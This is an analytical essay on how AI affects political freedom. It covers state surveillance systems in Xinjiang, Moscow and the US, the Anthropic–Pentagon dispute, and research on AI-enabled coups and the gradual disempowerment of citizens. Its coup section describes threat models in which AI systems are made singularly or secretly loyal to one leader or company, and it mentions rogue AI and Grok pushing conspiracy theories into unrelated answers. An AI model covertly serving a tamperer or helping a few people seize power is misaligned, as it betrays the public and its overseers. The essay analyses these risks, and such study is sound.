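
A human who formally makes the decision may also add very little scrutiny. The Israeli army said that its analysts checked whether Lavender's targets met the criteria of international law. According to the investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts spent only 20 seconds on each target, confirming that it was male, although the system had an error rate of about 10%. Lavender was used in war rather than to govern citizens, so it bears only indirectly on self-rule. However, a police officer with a long list of names and a daily quota could easily check them just as superficially.

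### What makes these systems dangerous

Four features recur in the study. Governments take data gathered for ordinary administration and use it for policing or political punishment. Laws have gaps and so fail to deter misuse. Users ignore the checks they are supposed to carry out. And some systems encode traits such as ethnicity or nationality, which makes it easier to single out vulnerable groups.

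Sfera illustrates the first two. Moscow introduced it as a convenient way to pay for the metro, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Former protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when they had not yet done anything. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts the security services and police.

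Flock Safety's American camera network covers more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police. Officers must record the reason for each search, but they often do so too vaguely for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper. Informal sharing between local users and federal agencies also gets around state laws on number-plate data.

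Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern. They conclude that AI-enabled authoritarianism is a current risk and does not depend on highly capable models. The Moscow and Xinjiang cases support this conclusion well. The study is weaker evidence about democracies, because they looked for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. British and Russian police both use face recognition with few legal limits, but a Londoner who joins a peaceful march is much less likely to be arrested than a Muscovite who does the same. The study also covered only six systems, chosen for their type, so it can't show how common such abuses are.

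### Unrest and face recognition in China

Cases like these don't show whether the police would have repressed people just as effectively without AI. The best statistical evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether local unrest leads police to buy face-recognition AI, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. The data cover 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

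Police buy AI where they expect unrest, so places with a lot of AI might have a lot of protests for that reason alone. To account for this, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but presumably not what the police bought in earlier years. They compared prefectures (administrative areas below the province) that had built up different amounts of police AI by the previous quarter, and found that weather favourable to unrest led to less unrest where police already had more AI.

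AI bought by other parts of government, such as offices with no policing role, had no such effect, which makes it less likely that wealth or general modernisation explains the result. Police bought more face-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest.

Police agencies with more AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is fairly direct evidence that AI reduces the number of people a government needs for surveillance. It also makes the harm harder to estimate, because some of the benefit to the government was a cheaper police force rather than a more effective one.

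The companies gained too. Two years after its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a firm was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, including some for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases lead to better AI.

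In a footnote, they attribute part of the state's ability to coerce to AI, but do not consider AI the main reason for China's political stability. Their data on unrest come from an international database of news reports, which misses protests that censors kept out of the news. The contracts also end in 2019, well before governments could buy capable language models. Later evidence, such as the study by Sania and colleagues, adds detail on how IJOP works and reports that it is still expanding, but does not estimate how much unrest it prevents.

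### The limits of China's system

In an essay summarised in Journal of Democracy's *AI's Democracy Dilemma*, the political analyst Valentin Weber writes that the Chinese Communist Party hopes to use AI networks for ever more detailed control, but argues that it cannot tame human unpredictability.

A system trained on past protests will tend to miss a new kind of protest. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions on some of the most closely watched streets in the world. They held up blank sheets of paper, which a list of banned slogans would not have caught.

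Unpredictability is a bigger obstacle to predicting protests than to punishing them afterwards. If police can identify most attendees within a week of a demonstration, they don't need to foresee it, and fear of being identified may keep people away from the next one. Errors can even help the government, because residents who don't know which purchase or phone call will bring the police to their door may avoid far more than the rules forbid. Weber's argument therefore makes total control look unlikely, but it gives less reason to expect people to be free to organise.

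### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the main conflict over government use of AI has been about what the government may do next. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied models to American defence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks without human involvement. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other developers accepted this standard but Anthropic refused.

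The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy some location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A few records reveal little, but an AI system could combine millions of them to show who attended which meeting. Amodei also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be so grave. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

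The Pentagon's main argument, made by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, was that a company must not have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic could not be trusted because it might alter its model during a war. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for the two banned purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

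At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to guard against sabotage, and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

On August 27 the California court ruled largely for Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, violating its constitutional right to free speech, and had denied it a fair hearing. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would. The government no longer disputed that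 the company had no access to its models once they were running on military systems.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law, a 2018 statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes much of the opinion, reports that the majority read this law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military would need new versions. The judges accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover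 "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The rulings can coexist because they apply different definitions of a supply chain risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The case was still open on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

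The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument that a company deciding which lawful operations may go ahead is also an unaccountable power, since voters elected the president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the more practical argument that the armed forces need certainty about a tool they depend on. But a requirement that operations be lawful protects people only as well as the law does. If Amodei is right that the law is out of date, the legislature ought to settle the matter, rather than the Pentagon or its supplier.

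Neither ruling found that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, so the dispute isn't evidence that this harm has begun. It is stronger evidence that a supplier's refusal is a weak protection. Anthropic's ban existed only in its contract, and the company could neither enforce it technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. As Henderson warned, whoever replaces Anthropic now knows what may happen to a company that refuses. The part of the dispute about weapons is more relevant to the argument that AI could replace soldiers who might disobey.

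### How much of the repression is due to AI

Governments jailed protesters long before they had face recognition. AI's contribution to repression is therefore the difference between what a government does with AI and what it would have done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so estimates depend on assumptions about how the police would otherwise have acted.

In Xinjiang, officials decided on mass detention and wrote the rules for it. An ordinary database could apply most of those rules, so the government would probably have detained very large numbers of people without AI. AI may contribute more to repression outside the camps, where cameras follow people who would once have gone unnoticed in a crowd. Its contribution also seems substantial in Moscow, where police could not pick out a few known protesters among millions of metro passengers by eye. Beraja and colleagues found that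 police AI reduced unrest in China, but they don't claim that the regime would be unstable without it.

AI could do a growing share of the work of repression even if the amount of repression stays the same. A government that can watch its critics with half the staff may keep doing so through a budget crisis that would once have forced it to stop. It also has fewer employees who might leak documents or refuse an order. These effects would appear only when the government came under strain, so arrest counts from quiet years would not show them.

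### Near-term for whom?

Whether AI is already harming political freedom depends on whose freedom is in question. It has harmed Uyghurs in Xinjiang for years. Amsterdam has tried a version of the technology on welfare claimants, but there is no comparable repression there. Researchers who say the damage is "already here" and those who say it is "a few years ahead" may have different people in mind.

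The Russian case is good evidence that facial recognition cameras would work in a country like the Netherlands, but very little evidence of whether Dutch police would arrest people for attending a rally, or whether Dutch courts would let them. Forecasts for a democracy therefore have to rest mostly on its politics. A government that wants such a system can now buy one that another state has already tested, which can shorten the time before it can use one. This matters most in countries where the rulers are willing but their police lack the technical skill.

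Harm in autocracies is still just as important. Someone who cares about political freedom everywhere should count the repression in Xinjiang as present damage, even if they judge their own country safe for now. People in autocracies also still have some freedom to lose. Where elections are a formality, street protest may be one of the few ways to influence the government, and face recognition makes protest much riskier.

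### How easily a government can dismantle a system

A surveillance system is more dangerous if a country can't easily remove it after a bad election. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, only Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck was formally dismantled. City officials had built it themselves, tested it in a pilot and published the results. Audits found bias, including more false flags for applicants who weren't Dutch, and the city gave it up. The conditions for removing it were unusually favourable, because few people relied on it yet and those who ran it were willing to look for faults.

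The difficulty is mostly political. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products from all military systems. Replacing one supplier's software is easier than giving up a capability, but the order suggests that a government can act within months when it wants to. A police force that finds its cameras useful usually doesn't want to give them up, and it can cite each burglary they help solve as a reason to keep them.

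Decentralised systems are hard to remove for a different reason, because no single body can switch off the whole network. If one American town cancels its contract for number-plate cameras, its residents will still drive past those of neighbouring towns. Even when a camera has visibly gone, outsiders can't easily confirm that every agency with a copy of its footage has deleted it.

These obstacles strengthen the case for setting legal limits on surveillance while a democracy is still building its network. Where the rulers already control the courts and use surveillance against their opponents, it may be too late for legal reform, and people who want to protect dissidents may have to rely on means such as secure communications and help from abroad.

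## The argument that a small group could seize power within years

Anthropic said it kept Claude out of weapons that attack without human involvement because the model was not yet reliable enough. But a reliable model could be worse for political freedom, because soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders and a weapon that reliably obeys its commander never would. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend this worry into a general argument that a few people could use advanced AI to take over a country, even an established democracy.

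The argument has four premises. Seizing and keeping power has so far required many people's cooperation. AI that is better than human experts could do those people's work. Very few people may control such AI. Courts, legislatures and other checks may not respond in time.

In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidson says that people would instigate the coup, so the argument doesn't require AI to turn against its users. According to the host's introduction, Davidson doesn't believe that anyone at the leading AI companies is planning a coup today. The concern is what ambitious people might do once they have the opportunity.

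### Why coups have needed so many people

In AXRP's *46* (2025), another podcast interview about the report, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers take power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the limits on their own power one at a time, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Military coups are very rare in established democracies. Executive coups are also rare, but Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders made it authoritarian, and Hungary's government has removed many checks on its power.

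Small groups have often seized power, which seems to contradict the first premise. Davidson explains how they succeeded by drawing on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers badly want to avoid fighting each other, so each tends to side with whoever they expect to win. If a minority can convince the others that it has already won, it may take over even if most soldiers preferred the old government. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough.

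The premise therefore needs rewording. Plotters can do without most people's active help, but they need most people not to interfere. That would be very hard to arrange in the United States, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. Keeping power takes even more cooperation. A military government in Ghana, which Davidson mentions, could not run the country without the rest of society and gave way to a more democratic government after discontent spread.

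### What changes if AI can replace people

Large projects have needed large workforces. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A leader has to persuade that many people that the work is worthwhile, or at least acceptable, but would not have to persuade an AI workforce.

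Davidson describes a "phase shift" at the point where AI can replace people completely. As long as AI only helps officials and soldiers with their work, the ruler still depends on them. Once it can do the whole job, the ruler can dismiss anyone who objects, and a general strike loses much of its force because AI and robots can keep the economy running. The shift may be more gradual than this suggests, because partial automation of work such as surveillance already leaves fewer people who could refuse.

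AI soldiers would also differ from human soldiers in how their decisions relate to one another. Suppose a coup succeeds only if none of the 90 army units outside the plot openly resists, and each unit independently has a 2% chance of resisting.

chance that no unit resists = 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 16%

If copies of a single AI system run all 90 units, they will probably all make the same choice, in which case the chance that none resists is 98%. Real soldiers watch each other, so their choices are not independent and 16% is too low for a human army. But the example shows why many slightly unreliable subordinates can be a strong check, unless they are identical. Identical units would also all refuse illegal orders if the developers had successfully trained the system to do so.

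An obvious objection is that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, partly because generals have good reasons to distrust a machine that might fail in battle. Davidson replies that rivalry between countries speeds up adoption, and cites the growing role of AI-controlled drones in recent wars. A coup also would not require a fully automated army. The plotters might win if a tenth of the forces were secretly loyal to them and the rest had instructions to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

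The drones are good evidence that armies at war quickly adopt weapons that help them at the front, but weaker evidence about coups. Holding a capital means guarding buildings and controlling crowds for weeks, and a country at peace has less reason to adopt weapons quickly. The objection therefore makes an automated military coup look very unlikely before the end of 2028, but gives much less reason to doubt one by 2036.

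It also has little bearing on executive coups, where civil servants matter more than soldiers at the start. Davidson gives the example of DOGE, the Trump administration's programme of cuts to the federal workforce. Dismissals met resistance partly because the state still had to function, and they would have been easier if AI could have taken over the work. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, reports that Russia's digital development minister thinks AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years, though governments often miss such targets.

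The political scientist Gunitsky doubts that automation would free a ruler from depending on other people, in an essay summarising an article he wrote with the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Engineers would still have to build, maintain and retrain the AI, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. They could delay a warning about a rebellion by a few hours or suppress it. Gunitsky and Schneier compare them to the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. Russia's government seems to understand this dependence. When IT specialists began leaving in 2022, it offered them cheap mortgages and deferments from conscription.

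Most autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad, so a ruler whose police relied on it could lose it overnight. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' largest AI data centre, under American law. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic complied by shutting them off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

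This is the best objection to the idea that AI can replace a ruler's helpers, at least for the next few years, but it has two limits. A prominent AI researcher told Gunitsky that AI systems would soon run without human help, and if that is right, the ruler will not need the engineers for long. More importantly, the Praetorian Guard replaced emperors with other emperors. Similarly, engineers who can betray a dictator make the dictator less secure, which could shorten the dictatorship without preventing it or giving citizens back their vote.

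### How a few people could come to control such AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty, where AI systems in the government or the armed forces openly obey one leader instead of the law or an institution.
- Secret loyalty, where systems appear to serve everyone but covertly serve whoever tampered with them.
- Exclusive access, where a small group can use AI far more capable than anyone else's.

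A head of government can demand openly loyal AI systems, and Davidson thinks American law might not clearly forbid this, because nobody wrote the law with robot soldiers in mind. Making systems secretly loyal requires technical skill and access during their development, so it is more of a risk from AI companies, foreign spies or insiders. Exclusive access requires a large lead over rivals.

Such a lead might come from automating AI research. Davidson estimates that roughly 1,000 top researchers drive progress in AI algorithms today. A company whose AI could match them might run millions of automated researchers, and progress would then become much faster. Even if the lead over rivals stayed the same length in time, it would become larger in capability:

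advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A company with a three-month lead has systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rivals' if capabilities double every year, and eight times as capable if they double every month. Rivals could shorten that lead by hiring the company's staff or copying its methods, and a shortage of chips might soon slow the faster progress.

The leading companies' models are currently close in capability. The blogger Zvi (2026) reported in *AI #195* in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability and was three points behind on another. 80,000 Hours lists further reasons power might stay spread out. Automated research might not speed up progress much, or the speed-up might end early enough for others to catch up. Competition might also push companies to keep offering ordinary customers better models.

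This is a strong objection to scenarios in which one company outgrows everyone else. However, indexes usually compare public models, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some models they have not released. Competition between companies also does little to reduce the risk from singular loyalty. A president with an obedient army needs only enough force to overcome opposition at home, and could get the AI from any of several similar companies.

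Rivalry between states can also either hinder or help a seizure of power. A democracy abroad might help people resist a dictator, or at least offer them refuge. But fear of a foreign rival is a common reason for giving a government emergency powers. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the United States, fearing China, puts all its AI development under one secret council, and company executives gradually gain control of the council.

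### Whether a government would stop a company

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a set of estimates from Forethought's newsletter, rates routes to power through a company leader as less likely than routes through a head of government. The main reason it gives is that a company trying to take over a country would have to get past the government, which has police, courts and an army and can see the company becoming very rich and powerful.

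The events of 2026 support this reasoning. The American government made Anthropic withdraw its two best models with a single order, and a month of lost sales is serious for a company. The Pentagon also excluded Anthropic from military work after a disagreement over contract terms. No AI company seems close to being able to resist such pressure. A company might still seize power by making itself indispensable before anyone was alarmed, or by hiding secret loyalties in systems that the government relied on, but either would require officials to miss the danger for a long time.

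A government strong enough to control AI companies is itself a danger if one person controls it. The orders that can stop a company from taking over can also be used to make it cooperate. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon a "warning shot". That seems fair as a description of how much pressure the executive can apply, but the dispute is not evidence that anyone in the government was planning a coup.

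### Whether the checks would respond in time

Hadshar doubts that existing checks and balances would keep working. In remarks that Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes, she says they evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and may not carry over to AI. A president can issue an order in a day, while a court may take months to rule on it and a legislature years to pass a law. If AI lets the executive do more each month, courts and legislatures fall further behind.

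The Anthropic case gives a rough idea of how far AI could advance before a court rules. The California court ruled about six months after the president's order. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it more than triples in six months. If a court took that long to stop an automated purge of the civil service, the old staff might already be gone and the ministry might be unable to work without the new system.

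Courts can act faster than this in an emergency by suspending an order until they have decided the case. But someone has to bring the case first, and noticing that there is an emergency may be harder. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that her big worry is that society will lose its ability to understand what is happening, either because technology is changing so quickly or because powerful people deliberately cause confusion.

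Public oversight of AI companies is also incomplete. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) criticises a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House in September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Such audits would do little to prevent a seizure of power that involved the board or the president.

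The best reason for optimism is that almost everyone would lose from a coup, including most powerful people. Davidson says that if they all know the warning signs, they can keep each other in check. Generals, judges, company directors and party leaders have strong personal reasons to object if one of them starts to take control of the rest. But the opposition in Venezuela had such reasons too, could see what was happening for years, and even had the future leader in prison for a time. An executive coup advances by small steps, and at each step many people may find it safer to wait.

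This premise depends more on politics and less on technology than the other three. It is more convincing for a country where the ruling party already controls the courts than for one where the opposition has just won a regional election and newspapers are still free.

### What the published estimates mean

According to the host of The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson, who is connected with Forethought, sees roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. The 2% presumably refers to a coup in an established democracy such as the United States, since coups happen somewhere in the world in most decades.

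In November 2026, nonplus put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Most of the estimated risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader total about 8%.

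| | Davidson's estimate | nonplus's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | About 10% | About 23% |
| Event | An AI-enabled coup | Fewer than 25 people control the future |
| Period | 30 years from 2025 | No end date for the event |
| Conditions | None stated | Superintelligence this century, and solved alignment |
| Basis | Personal judgment | Gut estimates and a simple model |

The 2025 and 2026 figures are for different events, neither of which includes the other, so they don't show that the danger more than doubled. A general could use AI to take over one country and still have no say in the rest of the world. As 80,000 Hours points out, no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so one coup may fall far short of control of the future. A dictator already in office could also gain that control without a coup, by overtaking other countries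 in AI.

The conditions matter just as much. To turn 23% into an unconditional probability, one has to multiply it by the chance that the conditions hold:

chance of control by fewer than 25 people ≥ chance of superintelligence this century × chance of solved alignment if it arrives × 0.23

Someone who gives superintelligence this century an 80% chance and solved alignment a 50% chance gets about 9%, while chances of 50% and 30% give about 3%. These are minimum figures, because a few people might also gain control in ways that don't meet the conditions, for instance with AI that falls short of superintelligence. The 9% is close to Davidson's 10% only by coincidence, since the two figures are probabilities of different events over different periods.

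Both estimates rest heavily on judgment, because nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled coup and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide and that the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a question into parts makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it adds no evidence, and small differences multiply. If a route has three steps, a person who gives each a 60% chance gets 22% for the whole route, while a person who gives each 40% gets 6%.

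The estimates are also not independent. Davidson works at Forethought, which published nonplus's figures, and Hadshar, a co-author of the coup report, wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours. According to the profile, only a few dozen people work on the problem. People who choose to study a danger tend to think it is larger than others do, but they also know more about it, so it is hard to know which way to correct their estimates. The figures suggest that several informed people consider the risk far from negligible, but they are too rough to show whether, say, 10% or 15% is closer to the truth.

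Neither figure gives a probability for the period before 2028 or before 2036. A reader could accept Davidson's 10% and still place nearly all of the risk in the 2040s. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says Davidson sees the risk as concentrated in the period when AI has become extremely powerful but governments have not yet adapted. The timing of the risk therefore depends on when that period begins.

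### What determines the date

Warnings that the period could begin soon date back to at least 2023. That year, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that superhuman AI could emerge "within the next few years" and threaten democracy. He was concerned with "rogue AIs", which would pursue harmful goals whether or not a person had intended them, a wider category than coups. He acknowledged that Yann LeCun, who shared the award, publicly disagreed with such warnings.

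Three years later, no government has fallen to AI. This doesn't refute Bengio, who wrote only that superhuman AI "could" emerge, and "a few years" has no clear end. Such warnings need dates that people can check. Zvi wrote in November 2026 that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, then added, "We also might not." At least one close observer therefore thinks very short timelines are possible, but the statement wouldn't be proved wrong if 2027 passed without such AI.

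Capability alone doesn't set the date. A system that could command an army is no use to a plotter if the army is still made up of people who take orders from officers. For a coup that works by replacing people, two things have to happen:

earliest date = the later of (AI can do the job, institutions depend on AI for the job)

If AI could run a brigade by 2029 but the army doesn't give it one until 2035, the danger from that brigade begins in 2035. If a tax office hands its work to AI in 2030, a president could use that AI against opponents five years before the brigade becomes a danger. Faster progress in AI would not bring the 2035 date forward unless it also led the army to adopt AI sooner. This is why people who follow AI research often give earlier dates than people who follow armies, even if they agree about the technology.

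The timing of a coup through exclusive access to advanced AI could depend almost entirely on the AI's capability, because a group with an overwhelming lead in strategy, persuasion and hacking might not need institutions to hand over any power. 80,000 Hours admits that this scenario sounds like science fiction, and it would require a much larger lead than any company appears to have now. If such a coup is possible, it could happen with very little warning.

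80,000 Hours' profile uses an invented scenario to show how the two conditions might combine. In it, AI matches human scientists at AI research in 2029, AI companies produce most federal tax revenue by 2032, and a few executives shape every major decision by 2035. All of this is a few years ahead, and institutions become dependent over most of that time. The dates are illustrative. Forecasts of when AI will match people across the board range from the next few years to the next century, and changing the scenario's first date would shift the rest.

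On present evidence, an AI-enabled coup in an established democracy is at least a few years away. Today's agents still have weak judgment, and no democracy has an army that could act without its soldiers. An ordinary executive coup could happen sooner, with AI helping to watch opponents or write propaganda. But it would still depend on many people's cooperation, so it would not be the new danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

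### Signs that would move the date

| What to watch | The date moves closer if | The date moves back if |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI does nearly all of it and progress speeds up sharply | Progress stays steady as AI does more of it |
| Gap between companies | One company keeps models far ahead of all its rivals' | Rivals catch up within months |
| Access within the state | Only the executive has the best models | Courts, legislators and opposition parties have them too |
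| Military command | Autonomous units answer to a single office | Several independent people must approve their use |
| Government staff | Ministries dismiss the people who could work without AI | Ministries keep enough staff to run services by hand |
| Officials who object | Leaders dismiss them and nobody intervenes | Courts or legislators protect them |

Davidson considers AI research the most important of these because it could speed up everything else. It is also among the hardest for outsiders to observe, since the companies decide what to publish. Military command and government staffing change more slowly, and the changes are recorded in budgets, laws and contracts. Journalists can often find out who has authority over a new drone unit, even when they can't find out how good a company's secret model is. Secret loyalties may leave no public sign, so their absence from the news is only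 weak evidence that they don't exist.

The Emirates' plan will test how quickly institutions come to depend on AI. If agents run half of federal operations by 2028, and the officials who used to do the work have left, then adoption can be much faster than sceptics about bureaucracies expect. But the plan could also be rolled back under pressure from officials, as happened with China's Zero Trust, a system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky reports that local governments began to roll it back in 2019 because the bureaucrats it monitored opposed it. As long as officials can do this, they still have the power to refuse a ruler.

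## The argument that citizens will lose influence slowly, over decades

Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives most citizens some influence over their rulers. Officials use the same kind of influence when they obstruct a ruler's software. Citizens could lose this influence even if nobody sets out to seize power.

In *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia*, the Spanish edition of their essay asking people to look beyond elections, Jackson and Woolley (2026) describe risks of this kind as grave but years or decades away. They ask what happens if, over the next two decades, industry lobbying and rivalry between great powers lead countries to adopt AI with little regulation. They set aside the possibility that AI escapes human control.

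### Three trends

Among other trends, they expect AI to replace contact between politicians and citizens. Representative government depends on politicians learning what people want and on people learning what politicians did about it. American agencies, for example, invite public comments before changing many rules. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million responses when it consulted on whether to stop requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. About a third came from automated accounts that telecoms companies had created, and another third from a single computer science student. AI now makes such comments easier to vary and harder to recognise.

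Some observers also expect pollsters to use AI to guess the views of people who no longer answer surveys. Jackson and Woolley object that polls and models leave out deliberation. When researchers brought 500 American voters together to discuss divisive subjects such as health and immigration, the voters' opinions moved closer together and they became less hostile to the other party. A prediction of their earlier opinions would have missed that change.

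Wealth could also turn into political power more easily. Jackson and Woolley argue that rich owners in a capitalist democracy put up with demands for redistribution partly because they need an educated workforce. Owners who believe that AI can replace those workers have less reason to accept such demands. Elections might continue, but mostly for show. Jackson and Woolley cite research that finds that inequality strongly predicts democratic decline, even in old democracies, though this doesn't necessarily mean that inequality causes the decline.

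The remaining trend is the decline of trustworthy news. Besides costing newspapers income, chatbots give a few companies more control over what people read, because a chatbot composes its answers while a social media platform mostly passes on what its users write. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, responded to unrelated questions with conspiracy theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. People noticed that at once, but they might not notice a subtler bias.

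These trends started at different times. Companies were flooding public consultations with fake comments in 2017, and newspapers were losing money long before chatbots existed, but workers in rich countries still have considerable bargaining power. A timeline of years or decades therefore fits the worst harm better than the earliest ones.

### How a government could stop needing its citizens

Most lists of AI's threats to democracy feature deepfakes, bots and polarisation. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* points out that these are ways to manipulate information in a political system whose balance of power stays much the same. The theory of gradual disempowerment is about changes to that balance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence governments and economies both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and without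 trying, because governments and economies can't run without human work and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to underestimate, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

The argument about governments is that a state has a reason to educate workers, keep them healthy and listen to their complaints because most of its revenue comes from them. The state also needs soldiers, police, officials and judges, who can refuse orders or use their own judgment when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence did much to produce democracy. They write that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that both countries became democracies after about two generations.

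AI could weaken each form of dependence. Taxes are the simplest case. Suppose a government collects $80 billion from people's wages and spending and $20 billion from companies. If AI then brings in another $100 billion in company taxes, people's share of the revenue falls from 80% to 40%, even though they pay the same amount. The government could then do without their cooperation more easily. AI that watches streets and does clerical work would similarly reduce its need for police and officials.

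States that live on oil revenue are the closest precedent. They need little tax from their citizens, and their rulers can pay for the loyalty of the army and leading families. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, makes the same comparison but says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, where many people live comfortably but can't vote their government out. Kulveit and colleagues call the similar outcome with AI relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while they lose their say. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle even to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, but relative disempowerment alone would be a severe loss of political freedom.

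Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on a government that no longer needed them, and it could threaten to cut their payments. AI companies could spend part of their profits lobbying against the tax. Countries that kept people in important jobs might also fall behind countries that did not.

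*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises theories that people will lose power gradually for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while they do. People who are losing their livelihoods still have votes for some time, and they can strike, riot or elect a government that restricts AI. The process can finish only if each step is small enough, or profitable enough for enough people, that people don't stop it.

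### Jobs and political bargaining power

Citizens could lose influence well before governments can do without them. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a feedback loop between inequality and weak democracy. If AI makes many people's work less valuable, its profits go to fewer people. The rich gain influence over politicians, corruption grows, and angry voters turn to populists. The weakened democracy is then less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality rises further. Their later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), warns that the loop could speed up sharply after a shock, such as AI displacing many workers.

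The loop requires much less from AI than gradual disempowerment does. It can operate while people still do most of the work and votes still count, because it depends on how the gains are shared and how voters react.

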